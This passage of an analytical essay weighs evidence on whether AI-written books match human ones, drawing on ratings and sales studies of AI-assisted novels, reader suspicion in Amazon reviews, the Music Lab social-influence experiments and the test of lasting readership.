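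A claim to beat the best human writers depends on the very top of the list, where this method is weakest. The full sample has 160 titles per category and month. In a category with 10,000 monthly releases, the sample would contain only about three of the top 200, so it can't reliably show whether an AI book was among the month's ten most popular.

### Why the gap narrowed

AI books have been catching up with human books in number of ratings. The table shows how many ratings a typical AI book received for every 100 that a typical human book received, in eight smaller categories such as women sleuths and world history. The figures follow from Reimers and Waldfogel's regression results.

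| Year of release | Compared with all human books | Compared with the same author's human books |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 65 |
| 2024 | 16 | 70 |
| 2025 | 22 | 71 |

The gap is far smaller between books by the same author, so most of it comes from differences in which authors use AI. More than 40% of books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by returning authors. Among returning authors, the less successful ones used AI more.

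Reimers and Waldfogel think AI's disadvantage for a given author shrank because the models improved. That is plausible, but the change from 65 to 71 is well within the margin of error, and it is only from 65 to 67 when they also account for how many AI books the author had already released. The models may have improved, or better authors may have started to use them.

Even the comparison between books by the same author is observational. An author may use AI for a quick sequel and write the book they care about without it, and the sequel might have done worse anyway.

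### Sales of self-published novels

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) used actual sales records in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. Three of the four researchers had also run the experiment with MFA-trained readers. The team randomly sampled 14,419 self-published novels, mostly romance, fantasy and mystery, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They split each novel's full text into passages and ran every passage through Pangram, so AI text in later chapters would count too. The table shows each group's share of sales and revenue up to 90 days after release, including pre-orders.

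| Share of text that Pangram flagged | Books | Sales | Revenue | Best-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

Novels with more than a quarter AI text sold, on average, 53% as many copies as novels with none. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers left out titles that had hardly sold, and many of those may have been AI books.

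The most successful AI novel earned $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year. By the second quarter of 2026, novels whose text was more than a quarter AI-generated accounted for about 20% of sales, up from almost none in early 2023. However, their share of new releases had also risen, so the increase in sales share doesn't show that the average AI novel had become more popular.

Sales also depend on how many other books compete for the same readers. The number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while revenue grew less than ninefold. In seven of eight genres, novels without AI text published in 2025 earned less per title than those from 2023, though human novelists are unlikely to have become worse in two years. Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that the gap in revenue per book between novels with and without AI text narrowed partly because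 human novels earned less. Reimers and Waldfogel, by contrast, found that usage of human books held steady while usage of AI books rose.

Neither study compares AI with the best human novelists. Nearly all the novels in the sales study are self-published, which excludes most famous writers. A novel in the highest AI group may also be up to three-quarters human-written, so human work may explain much of its success.

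### Why AI prose can win blind tests and sell less

In the experiment with MFA-trained readers, general readers chose fine-tuned AI excerpts over human ones 70% of the time. Amazon's customers are also mostly general readers, but they bought fewer AI books. They were also partly blind to which books used AI. None of the 14,419 novels had a disclosure saying whether it contained AI text, and Amazon requires authors to report AI-generated content but doesn't tell customers.

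Length may explain some of the difference, since readers may tire of prose they enjoyed in an excerpt. But a novel's dull middle can reduce sales only later, through bad reviews, fewer recommendations and readers who don't buy the next book. A tester could look for this by comparing how many readers bought the second book in AI and human series whose first books sold equally well.

The people using the tools also differed. Researchers prepared the excerpts in the experiment, while many of the AI books on Amazon come from beginners. Those books' poor sales are weak evidence of what a skilled novelist could do with the same model.

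Marketing may matter as much as the text. An established author has followers waiting for the next book, while someone who releases dozens of books a year has little time to promote each one. Neither study measured advertising. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that a prolific pen name could also become a brand whose readers like never having to wait, which would help AI books. AI books in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample were also cheaper, averaging about $8 compared with $16, which should have helped them sell.

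AI detectors could miss successful AI-written books. Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned excerpts that general readers liked so much, so a novel written with such a model would probably be classified as human. Reimers and Waldfogel offer some reassurance, because the share of books that Pangram flagged roughly matches the growth in releases since 2022. Huge numbers of undetected AI books are therefore unlikely, unless many existing authors switched to AI without publishing more. But a few hundred very good ones would not visibly change that comparison, and those books matter most for a claim about the best writing.

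False alarms matter less. The version that Chakrabarty and colleagues used wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts in one evaluation. If that rate applied independently to each of 300 passages in a novel, about 11% of novels written entirely by humans would have at least one flagged passage and end up in the middle group. Almost none would reach the 25% needed for the highest group.

### Suspicion among buyers

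Readers may also avoid books they suspect of being machine-written. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, looked for such suspicion in 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight non-fiction categories, from gardening to generative AI. A language model judged whether each reviewer accused the book of being AI-written.

It flagged 38 reviews, or 4.4%, but two of them did not mention AI authorship. Suspicion was most common for books about generative AI, where it appeared in 13 of 37 critical reviews, all of them about the same three books. The share was below 6% in every other category.

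A reviewer's accusation that AI wrote a book is weak evidence that it did. Two reviewers made this accusation about books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and seven others gave no reason for it. Dibia concludes that "AI-generated" is becoming a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Other accusations were more specific, and sometimes several reviewers of the same book reported the same problem, such as an author who didn't seem to exist.

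Accused books ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than books that nobody had accused (median rank 5.5 versus 7). Suspicion may still hurt sales, because a book that lost most of its buyers to suspicion would never have appeared on a bestseller list. Somebody who is put off by an AI-looking cover is also unlikely to buy the book and review it.

Still, if suspicion alone had halved the sales of AI novels, we would expect angry readers to mention AI in more than one critical review in twenty. The comparison is loose, since Dibia studied non-fiction bestsellers and Chakrabarty and colleagues studied self-published novels. Reviews of those 14,419 novels would be better evidence, because researchers could take AI and human novels that sold equally well at first and compare how often readers said they were written by AI.

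### The same songs in parallel markets

Two equally appealing books can sell very differently because of luck. We see only one history of the book market, so we can't tell how a bestseller would have done if its first few buyers had chosen something else. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), solved this problem by running several copies of the same market side by side.

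In the Music Lab experiment, 14,341 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Each world started with no downloads.

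The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no download counts. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly in any world and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Popular songs were also further ahead of unpopular ones when people could see the counts. This gap and the unpredictability were both greater in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity, as a bestseller chart does. Salganik and colleagues expect advertising and media attention to make social influence stronger still in real markets.

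By analogy, the AI novel that sold 80,431 copies probably had something readers liked, but it may not have been more appealing than one that sold 8,000. Luck matters less when a tester compares thousands of AI and human books, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. But if one group consistently has an advantage, such as existing fans, the comparison will still be biased.

Early popularity can also be false. In a follow-up study, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity then became real to some extent.

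In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) argues that such mistakes usually correct themselves. Suppose only 15% of readers would choose book A over book B on their own, but by chance 95% of the first buyers chose A. If the next buyers give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share drops to 75%. A's smaller lead then sways later buyers less, and B eventually overtakes it. A stays ahead only if people follow the crowd so closely that A's share never falls.

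Van de Rijt found this kind of correction in the Music Lab data. In the first experiment, the average correlation between a song's quality and its popularity rose from 0.63 in the first half of the downloads to 0.78 in the second, almost the 0.79 expected if nobody had seen the counts. In the second experiment it rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with an expected 0.75, so correction was slower or less complete when the songs appeared in order of popularity. Van de Rijt also notes that correction may fail when media attention or limited shelf space keeps people from finding the better option.

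In both papers, quality means what people choose when they can't see what others chose. A market that corrected itself perfectly would therefore show which books readers prefer, but it wouldn't reveal a merit that no reader had noticed.

### The test of time

If popularity gets closer to quality over time, a tester might wait to see which books people still read in fifty years. By then the advertising has ended, the author's friends have stopped writing reviews, a topical subject has lost its interest, and new readers have grown up with different tastes. A book that still sells has survived many independent judgments of the whole work, some by people who read it twice, as Hume recommended.

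Waiting can also show that the first readers were wrong. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly in Herman Melville's lifetime, and critics began to call it a masterpiece only in the 1920s. This suggests that almost all of a book's first readers can miss its merits, though the merits may always have been visible and tastes may have changed. Either way, the evidence for the book's quality came from later readers who saw its merits.

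But people can keep reading only what institutions keep available. Publishers have to reprint a book, teachers have to assign it, and somebody has to translate it. F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* sold disappointingly in 1925. During the Second World War, the American armed forces gave soldiers more than 100,000 free copies, and it later became a standard school text. The novel may well have deserved this, but other good novels of the 1920s never got the same chance. Luck matters even more over longer periods. Only seven of Sophocles' roughly 120 plays survive complete, and we can't conclude from this that the others were bad.

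Lasting readership is therefore better evidence for the books that have it than against those that don't. It is also harder to use for comparing AI with human writers when one group writes far more. If AI produces ten times as many novels as people do, it should produce about ten times as many lasting ones even if the two groups write equally well. A tester would have to compare the share of each group's novels that last, and make sure that publishers and schools gave both groups the same chance.

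The delay makes the test useless for training. A developer needs to know within days or weeks which of a model's drafts is better, and replaces the model long before anyone knows which of its novels will last. Reimers and Waldfogel projected their ratings to a book age of six years, and even that is too long to wait. The AI books in their study came out between 2023 and 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

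A developer could try to avoid the wait by training a model to predict which novels from the past have lasted. But a language model's training data already includes a great deal of writing about *The Great Gatsby*, so the model could give the book a high score because it is famous. Using only obscure novels would prevent this, but would leave out the books that lasted. The developer could disguise the famous ones by changing the names and rewriting the sentences, but the result would no longer be the text that readers admired.
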